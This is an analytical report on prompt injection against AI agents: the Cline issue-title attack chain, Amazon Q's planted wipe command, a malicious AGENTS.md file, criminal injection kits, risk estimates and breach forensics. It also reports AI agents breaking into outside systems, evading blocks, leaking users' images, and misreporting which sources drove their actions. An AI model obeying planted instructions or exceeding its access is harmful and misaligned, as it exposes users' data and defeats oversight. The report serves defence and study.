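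Cline is an open-source AI assistant for programmers. In December 2025 its developers added a bot to sort the problem reports, called issues, that people file on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. The bot used Anthropic's Claude and could run commands on a temporary machine. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue for it to read. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, explains how this put the credentials for publishing new versions at risk:

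1. An attacker files an issue with instructions in its title. The bot reads the title and runs the attacker's code.
2. The bot's machine can't change Cline's source code, but it shares a cache (a store of reusable files) with the system that builds Cline's nightly release.
3. The attacker's code overfills the cache. GitHub removes existing entries once the cache passes 10 gigabytes, and the attacker puts altered files in their place.
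4. The next nightly build loads those files, so the attacker can now run code on a machine that has access to the publishing credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until he made it public on 9 February. In *Clinejection*, he noted that the bot had been open to attack since it went live on 21 December.

Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes of his post and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which programmers install packages, so the exposed one stayed active. On 17 February somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

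### Whether the thief used the injection

Rizwan establishes that a stranger could have hijacked the bot and that somebody later misused a token the flaw had exposed. He attributes the misuse to the flaw but offers no record of the theft. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That can't be quite right, because Cline had already removed the bot by then. If the thief got the token through the bot, they must have done so by 9 February and waited to use it.

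A separate investigation supports that order of events. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker found Khan's test attack in public before Khan meant to release it, then used the injection to steal the secrets. The investigator used an AI tool but published the sessions so that others could check them. In a statement in the AI Incident Database, Khan says he ran his test on a copy of Cline's repository and did no overt testing on the original. Injection was therefore very probably a necessary step, although another report in the database calls the route only "suspected".

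The number of victims is uncertain. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a count by the blog grith.ai of about 4,000 downloads. Download counts can include automated builds and repeat installations, so fewer than 4,000 people may have received the package.

Cline says nobody accessed user data, and it describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project that poses no security risk. Grith.ai describes OpenClaw as an agent with full system access. Both descriptions can be accurate, but few companies would want such an agent installed on staff computers without their consent.

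The incident caused real harm outside a test, because Cline lost control of a publishing credential and an attacker changed what was on other people's machines. It fell well short of a major breach, mainly because the attacker chose a harmless payload. The attacker could have used the same credential to deliver a program that stole passwords.

### What carries over to browsers

Cline's bot was a confused deputy. It read text from strangers and could run commands, so an attack could work without any of Cline's staff clicking on anything. A support agent that watches a company's inbox is exposed in the same way, since it processes whatever arrives. The case is therefore a better guide to those agents than to AI browsers, which visit a page only when a user's task leads them there.

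The attacker also knew more about the target than someone attacking a browser agent, who has to guess what the victim will ask for. Cline is open source, so anyone could copy the repository and practise on the copy, as Khan did. The bot could also run commands without confirmation, which AI browsers request before many sensitive actions.

The largest difference is scale. Attackers reached thousands of machines by hijacking one bot, because it shared a cache with a release system. A hijacked browser agent normally exposes one person's accounts, so a comparable attack would have to work on thousands of users separately.

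The exception is a user who can publish to many people. LayerX and Zenity both reached GitHub repositories through browser agents in their tests. If the owner of a popular package browsed with a logged-in agent, a planted instruction could in principle cause the same kind of harm as Cline's issue title did. No known attack has done this to a real victim.

### Two attacks on programmers' assistants

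In July 2025, an outsider inserted a prompt into the code editor extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers. The prompt instructed the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it to users in an official release. The company later said that a syntax error had stopped the prompt from running and that the attack had affected no customer resources.

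The outsider got the prompt into Amazon's extension through a GitHub token with too many permissions, which is an ordinary configuration mistake. The outsider planned to use the injection to cause destruction, whereas in Cline's case injection was how the attacker got in. Training a model to distrust web pages and emails would not necessarily have protected Amazon's users, because the prompt was part of the product's own code.

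This makes the case a poor model for attacks on AI browsers, where the attacker usually controls only a page. But it shows that a vendor can accidentally send planted instructions to all its users. AI browsers also receive regular updates, and an attacker who altered an update would not need to lure anyone to a page.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a case more closely linked to browsing. Forever Security, the firm behind the BragJack research, found a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers use files with that name to give coding agents standing instructions, so the agents look for them. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which can keep someone logged in to an account.

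The firm says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It could not establish how the file arrived, but it assumes that a compromised website made the browser download it, since browsers save some types of file without asking. In the firm's tests, the file worked on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The malware was a package made about two years earlier for a different campaign.

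If that account is right, a criminal planted instructions on a real victim's machine, intending serious harm. It's less clear how far the customer's own agent followed them, and the only source is a company that sells protection. The attack also worked only if a coding agent ran in the Downloads folder and treated the file as a trusted source of instructions. An AI browser that never looks for such files would not be exposed in the same way, though it might deliver the file.

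### Breaches that only look like prompt injection

The Salesloft Drift theft is probably the large breach most easily mistaken for prompt injection. Drift, run by the firm Salesloft, was a sales chatbot that companies put on their websites. In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens to copy business records from the Salesforce systems that customers had connected to Drift. Google's security researchers said more than 700 organisations might be affected.

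An access token lets one program into another without a password. Salesloft's investigation traced the theft to an intruder who got into its GitHub account and then into Drift's cloud systems, where the tokens were. The thieves didn't need to manipulate the chatbot, and would have got the same records if Drift had used a simple menu and no language model.

The following month, Noma published ForcedLeak, a demonstration of stealing Salesforce records by prompt injection that had no victims. Because the two stories appeared so close together, people could easily misremember them as one confirmed theft by prompt injection, although the real theft didn't involve it.

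In a second group of cases, the agents belonged to the AI companies themselves. The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted its models may have got into dozens of organisations, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An earlier case involved the Australian government. Google and Meta have also said their models broke into outside systems.

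Nobody has reported that planted instructions caused these intrusions. METR, a research organisation, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test's scoring software worked. Mohammed Aboul-Magd of the technology company SandboxAQ told The National that the Australian case "wasn't a criminal attack". He said that an agent doing research got around the blocks meant to stop it, and that nobody noticed for months.

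These incidents matter for AI safety, but scanning web pages for hostile text would have done little to prevent them. OpenAI also said that its research agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. To the people affected, this may feel the same as having the images stolen through a malicious web page. But there was no attacker to keep out, so the remedy is for the company to constrain its own agents.

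The National reports these cases alongside a valid warning that a malicious email or a hidden line on a web page can redirect a user's agent. Readers could wrongly conclude that hidden text caused the intrusions, and a database that classifies news articles by topic could mislabel the cases in the same way.

In September 2026, Singapore's data protection commission published details of what it called the first AI-related breach reported to it. The breach resulted from an incomplete prompt, not prompt injection. According to The Straits Times' *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed*, an employee of a food company asked an AI tool to write a program for sending marketing emails in batches, but did not specify that the program should hide customers' addresses from one another. Each email therefore exposed up to 1,000 addresses. The commission blamed human error and the lack of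 proper testing.

Stolen prompts can also be confused with prompt injection. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that researchers led by the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys. The researchers concluded that at least three providers had exposed data. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred of the keys and tested some within hours. Real customers' prompts had passed through the same systems, so the thieves had probably copied those too. The thieves took the text from the companies handling it and didn't need a model to obey them.

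In other cases, intruders used AI as a tool. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that a start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic in less than 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached some sales, staff and IT systems and obtained contact details for certain customers and partners. The agents did what their operators wanted, and got in through flaws in other companies' business software.

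Bank customers have been giving AI agents access to their accounts, and Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that some of these agents acted independently of their instructions. An agent might do this because it read a planted instruction or because it made a mistake. A senior bank official said that banks struggle to tell an authorised agent from one that has gone rogue. No one in the article alleges injection, so these cases don't belong in the count, but a real injection could look much the same to the bank.

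### The 21 "promptware" attacks

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt injection has developed into a form of malware, which it calls promptware, and divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker gets text to the model, overcomes its refusals, explores the system, secures lasting access, sends new commands, spreads to other systems and achieves the final goal. Many attacks skip some of these stages.

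The researchers applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. According to the abstract, at least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages, which it presents as proof that the threat isn't merely theoretical. The introduction puts the number at at least 15, but the summary table and the paper's full list of cases both give a total of 22. Fifteen of those 22 date from 2025 or January 2026, so the introduction probably gives the total for that period as if it covered the whole study.

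These discrepancies matter less than the fact that all 22 cases appear to be demonstrations by researchers. Earlier sections covered several of them, including EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and ZombieAgent. The paper names no outside victim for any of them. The cases are good evidence that researchers can carry out complex attacks, often on real products, but they remain at the first of the five levels.

Brodt and colleagues name one financial loss among the other 14 cases. In November 2024, a player talked an AI agent called Freysa into transferring $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The money was the prize in a public game whose organisers invited people to pay to send messages and try to persuade the agent to release it. The attack was a direct injection and had only three of the seven stages.

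The number of stages is therefore a poor measure of harm. EchoLeak reaches four stages partly because the scheme counts an email waiting in a mailbox as a foothold. That is reasonable, since the assistant may retrieve the email repeatedly, but almost any attack by email would meet the same criterion.

The paper also finds that attacks have become more elaborate. None of its three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from the final period. Products gained memory and more tools over those years, which gave researchers more to attack. But the paper covers prominent cases, and researchers have more reason to publish a new multi-stage attack than another simple one, so the trend is weak evidence of what criminals were doing.

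### Injection tools for sale

There is more direct evidence that criminals have become interested in prompt injection. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that they were developing tools to target AI agents. The article draws on research that the email-security company Proofpoint published in July. That research describes criminals building and advertising tools, although the headline suggests that they have already changed their methods.

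Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes what the company's researchers saw on closed criminal forums. Sellers offered subscriptions from about $150 a month for software that puts planted instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Much of the software copied published research. One tool produced an email with white text on a white background, and another disguised the instructions as a meeting agenda.

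The calendar tool is the most worrying of these, because an invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings might then read it. In Proofpoint's example, the instructions were to upload data to a place the attacker controlled and then delete the planted text. If that worked, the victim would have little chance of finding out how the data got out.

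Sellers were also planning to put instructions in online adverts, for example in the text description of an image. The attack could then reach users on sites they rightly trust. Chrome withholds embedded content from unrelated sites to guard against this kind of problem, but not every AI browser has an equivalent.

Some of the tools may not work. One PDF contained an instruction to send spreadsheets to an outside address, but in a part of the file that an AI system might never read, a point Proofpoint itself called "debatable". VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, raised no alarm about the file. Ordinary antivirus software has little to detect in such a file, whether or not the attack would succeed, because the only harmful content is a sentence of text.

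Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from researchers, even though it sells protection against malicious email and has a reason to warn about new kinds. It names no victims and gives no number of buyers. An advertised price doesn't prove that anyone has bought the product, and criminals also sell one another products that don't work.

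The threat-intelligence firm Bitsight followed discussion on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect models to tools) rose by 67%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). That figure combines the three topics, so mentions of prompt injection alone might have risen much more or hardly at all. All AI-related discussion on the forums grew by 45%, so if the three topics were part of that total, their share of it rose by only about 15%.

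Jailbreaking remained the most discussed AI topic on the forums, and much of the other activity used AI as a tool or as bait. One seller offered a hacking agent that runs on stolen access keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. A separate campaign used about 7,600 fake GitHub repositories to spread malware, and more than 800 of them posed as add-ons for AI agents. These add-ons can infect an engineering team that installs them, even if no model follows a planted instruction.

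## Whether large breaches will come: incentives, arithmetic and forecasts

Criminals now advertise tools for planting instructions, and researchers have hijacked most of the well-known AI browsers. Yet the most serious confirmed case is still Cline's, in which an attacker added unwanted software to about 4,000 downloads. At least five things could explain why no worse case has been confirmed. Thieves may have easier methods, or too few people may give agents useful access. Products may differ too much for one attack to work widely. The defences may be working, or thefts may be going unnoticed.

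It matters which of these is right, because some of them would stop protecting people as agents spread.

### Easier ways to steal

Google's April 2026 study of planted text noted that criminals weigh the effort and expense of a method against the likely gain. In Google's view, attackers used to see indirect prompt injection as exotic and difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. A fake login page avoids both problems because it needs only a victim who types in a password, whether or not that person has an AI agent.

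Two large recent incidents fit this explanation. The Salesloft Drift thieves attacked a chatbot company with stolen access tokens, and the people who took over Instagram accounts asked the support assistant for access to them. Neither group needed to plant any text. A gang that had a working injection tool but still made its money from phishing would be stronger support. Repeat sales of the tools that Proofpoint saw on criminal forums would count against the explanation.

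This protection could also disappear. Google expects attacks to grow because more capable agents are more valuable targets and criminals have begun using their own agents to make attacks cheaper.

### How many people use agents

Ipsos and the research organisation Epoch AI surveyed 2,021 American adults in March 2026 (Ipsos, 2026). About half (1,032) had used an AI service in the past week, and 9% of those had at some point used an AI system that completes tasks by itself. That is between 4% and 5% of all adults, not counting anyone who had tried such a system but used no AI that week. The figure includes people who tried one only once, and not every such system is a browser agent.

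Assistants built into other software were more common. Of the same 1,032 people, 27% had used AI inside another app, such as Copilot in Word or Gemini in Gmail, which is about one in seven of all adults. An attacker looking for many victims would probably do better to target these assistants than AI browsers, although someone who uses Copilot in Word doesn't necessarily give it access to a whole mailbox.

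Suppose a criminal gets a message in front of 10,000 American adults. The Ipsos figures suggest that about 450 of them have ever used an agent. If we assume that a tenth of those had an agent read the message while logged in to something valuable, the attack could reach 45 people. If we also assume a 2% success rate, it would succeed against about one. A phishing message sent to the same 10,000 people would do better if it fooled just two of them.

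Standalone AI browsers have struggled to find users. According to Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026), Atlas failed to find an audience in nine months, Comet was losing momentum, and the makers of a third browser, Dia, had retreated to business customers. OpenAI closed Atlas in August but moved its agent into a new ChatGPT desktop app, a change that The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes as a reshuffle.

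That move could expose more people, because users no longer have to switch browsers to get an agent. In the Ipsos survey, 31% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, compared with 2% for Perplexity. If even a small share of ChatGPT's users turn on its agent, they could outnumber everyone who installed Atlas.

Payments by agents are also rare so far. In October, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that volume remained low, although Visa saw promise in payments between businesses. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said the market was in its "early days". According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, he said the numbers were not yet significant overall but were rising every week.

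Visa found in September 2026 that 72% of American consumers had used an AI assistant but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them. In a separate survey by Okta, which sells login and identity software, 31% said they would probably let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. Among early adopters, the figure was 62%, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. Early adopters are also the people most likely to have an agent, so the average for all consumers understates the risk among actual users.

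If limited access has kept losses down, losses should grow with adoption and appear first where agents have the most freedom. The Cline case is consistent with this, because its bot could run commands without human approval, but one case is not enough to establish a pattern.

### Whether one attack fits many products

Some evidence suggests that attackers would have to tailor their text to each target. Zenity's first page worked on Comet but failed on Atlas, which carried out the whole task only after the researchers rebuilt the page. If such differences were the main barrier, most planted text would work on only one product.

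In other tests, however, the same attacks worked on several products or models. Horne (2026) reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that LayerX's game-like puzzle made all six tools it tested leak data. In the public contest described earlier, attacks that had beaten the most robust models often worked on the others too. Differences between products add work for an attacker, but they are unlikely to explain why thefts are so rare. A criminal could also avoid the problem by attacking a single product with millions of users.

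### Defences and unnoticed thefts

Models have become much harder to fool, and the newest ones resist nearly all attacks in their makers' tests. This may help explain why 2026 has been quiet, but not why 2025 was. That July, Comet followed instructions in a Reddit comment, and Perplexity's first fixes failed. Anyone who read Brave's post in August could have tried something similar on Comet's users. Either criminals didn't try, because they had better options or too few targets, or they did and their victims never found out or never went public.

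Browser makers could show how much their defences help by publishing how many serious attacks they block. Many blocked attempts and few successes would suggest that the defences are preventing breaches, while few attempts would suggest that criminals aren't yet interested. Websites can also prevent attacks by barring agents. Digiday reported that Amazon had barred Meta's Muse agent from its shop, which also keeps out anyone who hijacks that agent.

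Some thefts may go unnoticed because a hijacked agent leaves few signs that its user would recognise, and those few can look like the agent's ordinary mistakes. Visa tested 22 AI models on 15 simulated shopping tasks, and they failed 42.8% of the runs. About 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, so in roughly 23% of all runs the model bought something that didn't meet the customer's needs, or bought it without asking enough questions to know. A customer used to errors at that rate might blame an unwanted order on the agent's judgement rather than an attacker. Finding unnoticed thefts in companies' old logs would strengthen this explanation.

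Easier methods and limited access are the best supported of the five explanations. Both fit 2025 as well as 2026, but both could weaken quickly if agents become common.

### A rough estimate

A simple calculation shows how far the possible number of victims depends on a few unknowns:

harmful hijackings = planted pages × share with a harmful goal × success rate × share of sessions with the needed access

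For the first term, the live collection described earlier contains 58,036 pages that a deployed agent had read and language models judged to contain an injection. Injections as originally written succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks in sandbox tests by Chen and colleagues, depending on the model. At those rates, agents would obey about 280 to 2,300 of the pages. When an attacker could revise the text, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven models, was 30.66%. At that rate, agents would obey about 17,800 pages.

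Those totals include harmless goals and are calculated as if every agent had the access an attacker wanted. The table gives low and high values for each remaining term.

| Term | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pages with a harmful goal | 1.1% | 61% | 55 |
| Success rate | 0.49% | 30.66% | 63 |
| Share of sessions with the needed access | 5% | 50% | 10 |

The low figure for harmful goals is the share of Khodayari and colleagues' collection that attempted theft or destruction. The high figure is the share of BrowseSafe++ injections that the researchers labelled as attempts to cause an unauthorised action or exfiltrate data. The access figures are guesses.

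The formula gives 0.16 hijackings (so probably none) with every term at its low value, and about 5,400 with every term at its high value. Middling guesses (10% harmful, 2% success and 20% access) give 23. This range is too wide to predict much, but the calculation can show which numbers would be most worth measuring.

The success rate affects the result more than any other term in the table. It has the widest range, and an attacker can raise it just by rewriting the text. It also depends on the model. When the attacker's goal was to change something in the user's applications, revised attacks succeeded on 7.90% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 91.41% with Kimi K2. With the other terms at their high values, those rates give about 1,400 and about 16,200 hijackings.

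The formula omits how many agents visit each page, which may matter even more. Chen and colleagues removed duplicates, so a page counts once whether one agent read it or 10,000 did. In practice, the formula's terms also depend on one another, because a serious thief will both revise the text and put it where logged-in agents are likely to find it, such as an inbox. One such message could do more harm than all the other planted text combined, but it would barely change an average over 58,036 mostly unrelated pages.

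There are other reasons not to treat any of these totals as a forecast. The pages are suspicious ones that a single agent read, and the success rates come from a sandbox without the browser makers' safeguards. A hijacking also doesn't always lead to a loss. If most planted text is as harmless as Google's scan suggested, the true share of harmful goals is near the bottom of the range, although the labels in BrowseSafe++ don't support this.

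### How small harms could become a large one

A hijacked agent normally exposes one person's accounts, so a major breach would need to reach many people. One possibility is a message that spreads by itself. Each hijacked agent sends the planted text to its user's contacts, and some of those contacts have agents that read it and do the same.

Suppose each hijacked account messages *n* contacts. A share *a* of them have an agent that reads the message while logged in, and the attack works on a share *s* of those agents. Each hijacking then causes *R* = *n* × *a* × *s* more. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak shrinks with each round and dies out. If *R* is above 1, it grows until no vulnerable accounts are left or somebody stops it.

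With 200 contacts, an outbreak would grow if *a* × *s* were above 0.5%. If *a* is 4.5%, from the Ipsos survey, and *s* is Sonnet 5's 7.90%, then *R* is about 0.7, and each original victim would lead to about two and a half more before the outbreak died out. The 4.5% is a high estimate, because it assumes that everyone who has ever tried an agent lets one read messages from friends. But if the share of people with such agents doubled, *R* would rise to about 1.4, and the tenth round alone would add about 34 new victims for each original one. A period without serious outbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the next doubling in use will be safe.

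Few people seem to be trying to make injections spread. Only 143 of the 38,675 injections in BrowseSafe++ had that goal. An email assistant that processed every incoming message and could reply without asking would spread an injection much more easily than Atlas did in Zenity's WhatsApp attack, which depended on each recipient making a particular request.

A large breach is more likely to come from a single flaw in a widely used product, because the attack wouldn't have to spread from person to person. To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker only had to email someone who used Copilot, and in the Ipsos survey 10% of American adults had a paid Copilot subscription through an employer or school. A criminal who had found the flaw first could have emailed employees at many companies on the same day.

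Vendors' central control of their services also limits the damage. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers for every customer at once, although the fix took about five months. A mass mailing might have led to a faster fix, because thousands of similar emails would have been easier to notice than one researcher's test. An attacker with a flaw like this would have to choose between a large campaign that might end within days and a quiet one against a few valuable targets. Only the large campaign would be likely to become a major public breach while under way.

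A malicious browser extension could reach several products at once. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that BragJack could manipulate agents in five products. A criminal who took over a popular extension would already have code on many people's computers. Theft through such an extension might be a major breach involving AI browsers, but it wouldn't depend on planted text.

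Spending limits restrict how much an attacker can steal through an agent's purchases, even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Digiday reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. If every victim had chosen the $200 cap, an attacker would need 5,000 successful orders to get $1 million worth of goods, and somewhere to have them delivered.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

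In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the firm as telling security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner's main criticism was that the default settings put convenience ahead of security.

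Indirect prompt injection was only one of Gartner's reasons. It also warned that agents might make mistakes, buy the wrong things at a company's expense, or give away passwords on a phishing site, and that employees might have an agent complete their security training.

No known large breach has since come through an AI browser, but this doesn't prove Gartner wrong, because it recommended a precaution and didn't predict a breach by a certain date. Companies that followed the advice would also have had fewer breaches to report. Visa's shopping tests suggest that the warning about bad purchases was reasonable, although the tests didn't include checkout or payment.

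The advice has become harder to follow. A company could ban Atlas or Comet as separate programs with little inconvenience, but agents are now built into Chrome, Edge and the ChatGPT app, which staff may need for other work. Companies would now do better to control what an agent can reach and whether it can act while logged in.

### Other predictions and how they have turned out

Also in December 2025, David C warned of a wave of breaches, on the assumption that developers would connect models to important systems without understanding the flaw. Almost a year later, that wave has not come, and Cline is the only confirmed case close to what he described. But he gave no date, and the damage from SQL injection built up over about a decade, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

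OpenAI predicted that month that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. According to Fox News, it also acknowledged that agent mode gave attackers more to target, and Anthropic and Google had both argued for limits built into the design of agents as well as constant testing. OpenAI's prediction has held up so far, as researchers kept finding ways into its products throughout 2026 even though its models became much better at resisting attacks in tests. In November, OpenAI launched a wallet for ChatGPT to encourage purchases by agents, which suggests that it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

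Google's April 2026 forecast of larger and more sophisticated attacks is harder to judge. Proofpoint's report on criminal tools, three months later, gives some support for the forecast of greater sophistication. The number of distinct new injections in Chen and colleagues' collection fell to 3,761 in the third quarter of 2026, up to 21 September, about half the second-quarter figure. Because of how the researchers sampled pages, these counts don't show whether attacks are growing in scale.

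Willison was sceptical of browser agents in 2025 partly because the attacks were easy to demonstrate, but demonstrations have been a poor guide to the number of victims. If Schneier was right in 2026 that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks, future losses should come mostly from older models, unusual settings and products that nobody has tested carefully.

Payment companies have money at stake in these forecasts, and Mastercard wants people to feel safe paying through agents. The Paypers reports that Mastercard expects criminals to use AI to create more weaknesses, but its managers don't expect its security business to suddenly grow faster. These expectations aren't about prompt injection. Mastercard's new product Verifiable Intent records what the buyer wanted as part of the payment. That record could help a bank spot an order that the buyer's own agent placed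 on an attacker's instructions, provided that the attacker's planted text couldn't influence the record too.

Mastercard also expects the 2026 holiday season to speed up the adoption of shopping agents. If losses have been low mainly because few agents could spend money, that protection will start to weaken as more shoppers let agents make purchases.

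## What evidence would show that breaches are happening

Thefts by prompt injection could become more common without the public hearing about them, because they look much like other thefts and disclosure laws rarely require organizations to report the method.

### An imagined leak

Suppose an accountant is signed in to her firm's online file store. On Monday she asks the agent in her AI browser to compare office chairs on four websites. On Thursday a client's tax returns are for sale on a criminal forum. The file store's log records her account downloading them on Monday afternoon, from a Mac with the same screen size and processor as hers.

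The log entry would look the same whether the agent copied the files because of a planted instruction on one of the furniture sites or malware on her laptop copied them. The agent uses her login and her computer. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise browser agents, found that Atlas, Comet, Claude and a tool called Browser Use all reported the real attributes of the Mac they ran on. A thief with her password could also have imitated her computer's details.

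If she had ever asked an AI tool to summarise those tax returns, a thief could have taken them from the company that processed the request, without going through her account. Thieves got some of the fake passwords in Dragos's test prompts that way. Cybernews also reports that some providers appeared not to honour customers' privacy settings.

The way the visitor used the file store might help show whether it was a person or software. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) recorded 720 visits to websites by people, simple bots and AI agents. People generally moved the pointer and scrolled more, while agents paused for longer between requests. The paper's four classifiers all recognised every human visit in the test, though those 24 visits came from only four people. The classifiers' only mistakes were between bots and agents. Such data might therefore rule out a thief who logged in by hand, but it would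 be less useful for ruling out one who used a script.

### Records that would settle it

Three records together would make a strong case for injection:

1. **What the model read.** A copy saved at the time, with its source, contains an instruction to send files to an outside address.
2. **What the agent did.** Its action log has it opening the file store after reading that text and sending the tax returns to the same address.
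3. **What the user asked for.** The accountant's request mentions neither the files nor the address.

Malware or a stolen password wouldn't explain that combination. The third record also helps rule out an attack like BragJack, in which a malicious extension sends the agent a command as though the user had typed it.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test on payments by AI agents in a simulated bank. A program took a value from the agent's action, such as the recipient's account number, and searched for it in the user's request and in everything the agent had read beforehand. The test works well when the attacker has to supply something distinctive. It would be less useful if the agent only deleted files, or if the attacker encrypted the address, as in the attack on Grok.

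Other records are easier to get but are consistent with more explanations. For example, *FALC* (2026), a proposed model for AI forensics, notes that AI providers typically keep usage and billing records.

| Record on its own | What it could establish | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| File store's access log | Which files left, and when | Injection, malware, a stolen password or a mistake by the agent |
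| AI provider's billing record | An agent was running at the time | All of the same explanations |
| Furniture page, revisited on Thursday | What the page contains now | Different text on Monday, or text that only agents receive |
| Clean malware scan | No known malware is on the laptop now | Malware that deleted itself, a stolen password or injection |

### Why investigators may not have them

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the files left behind by OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attacker installed on other people's machines. They found that its transcripts store the conversation and match each tool use to its result. An investigator can often trace an action back to the message that led to it. But OpenClaw doesn't keep the full input it assembled for the model at each step, and its memory files may have changed by the time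 anyone looks.

Repeating the session may not help, because the model can act differently the second time. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file.

Yun and colleagues had the same difficulty with their simulated bank. They completed 694 runs, some with planted instructions and some without, before studying the records. Fixed rules classed 23 runs as incidents, meaning the agent had done something unauthorised, and left 277 unresolved. Only three of the incidents had a recorded link to a suitable earlier input. The researchers then tried to reproduce one incident, twice with the suspect text and twice without it. The incident never recurred, so they couldn't tell whether the text had been necessary.

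At least five of the 23 incidents occurred in runs where no attack text had reached the agent, a rate of 1.9% across the 262 runs in those groups. The rate was 4.2% (18 of 432) in the groups assigned an ordinary planted instruction. If the lower rate applied there too, about eight of those 18 incidents would have happened anyway. The numbers are small and the agents used cheaper models, but an unauthorised action isn't proof of an attack, even when there is planted text nearby.

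An agent's own explanation of why it acted cannot replace proper records. In a separate set of attack runs, Yun and colleagues told agents to list the sources behind each action. In all four runs that ended in an incident, the agent left the planted document off its list for the first unauthorised action. Gruber and Hilgert add that several AI companies now encrypt their models' reasoning and provide only summaries, which may omit what influenced the model.

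Investigators who use a model to read the logs can also become more confident than the evidence justifies. Yun and colleagues withheld the table that linked an agent's citations to its documents, then asked Claude Sonnet which document the agent had cited. In 26 of the 28 cases that needed the table, Sonnet gave an answer the evidence didn't support, though 22 of these guesses were correct. A simple matching program answered correctly, or correctly declined to answer, every time.

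### What businesses can collect

Microsoft (2026) wrote in June that security teams were already investigating prompt-injection attempts involving Copilot. Microsoft's audit records cover who used Copilot, when, and which files or emails it opened. For each file or email, Microsoft also records whether it detected an injection.

That is more than many products provide, but the detector can miss attacks. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier, so an item without a flag could still have contained an attack. TechInformed reports that the audit logs don't store the full text of prompts and answers, which investigators have to get from other Microsoft tools. If nobody preserved the malicious email, investigators may know that Copilot read a message without knowing what was in it.

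Companies that used Atlas could collect far less. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, the browser didn't supply logs through OpenAI's compliance service or connect to companies' security monitoring, and users could clear their own browsing data. OpenAI may have had its own records, but the lack of reported business breaches through Atlas is still weaker evidence that none happened than it would be if customers could have checked.

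OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes better coverage for ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, where authorised administrators can retrieve logs of conversation messages. Those messages wouldn't necessarily include the text of every page an agent read.

A better log would connect each action to the material that led to it, because a planted instruction may pass through several steps before it does harm. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a log that keeps those connections and reveals any later tampering. The log would also contain a lot of private material, since it would have to cover what the agent read. Companies would need to protect it, and some customers might reasonably prefer that it didn't exist.

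### Who has to report a breach

The accountant's firm would have to report the leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The law exempts breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk. Stolen tax returns would probably count as a high risk, in which case the firm must also tell the client.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Usual deadline | Must the report name prompt injection? |
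|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the data, to its regulator and sometimes the people affected | 72 hours for the regulator | No. It must describe the nature of the breach |
| US securities rules | A listed company, to the public | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | No. It must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and impact |
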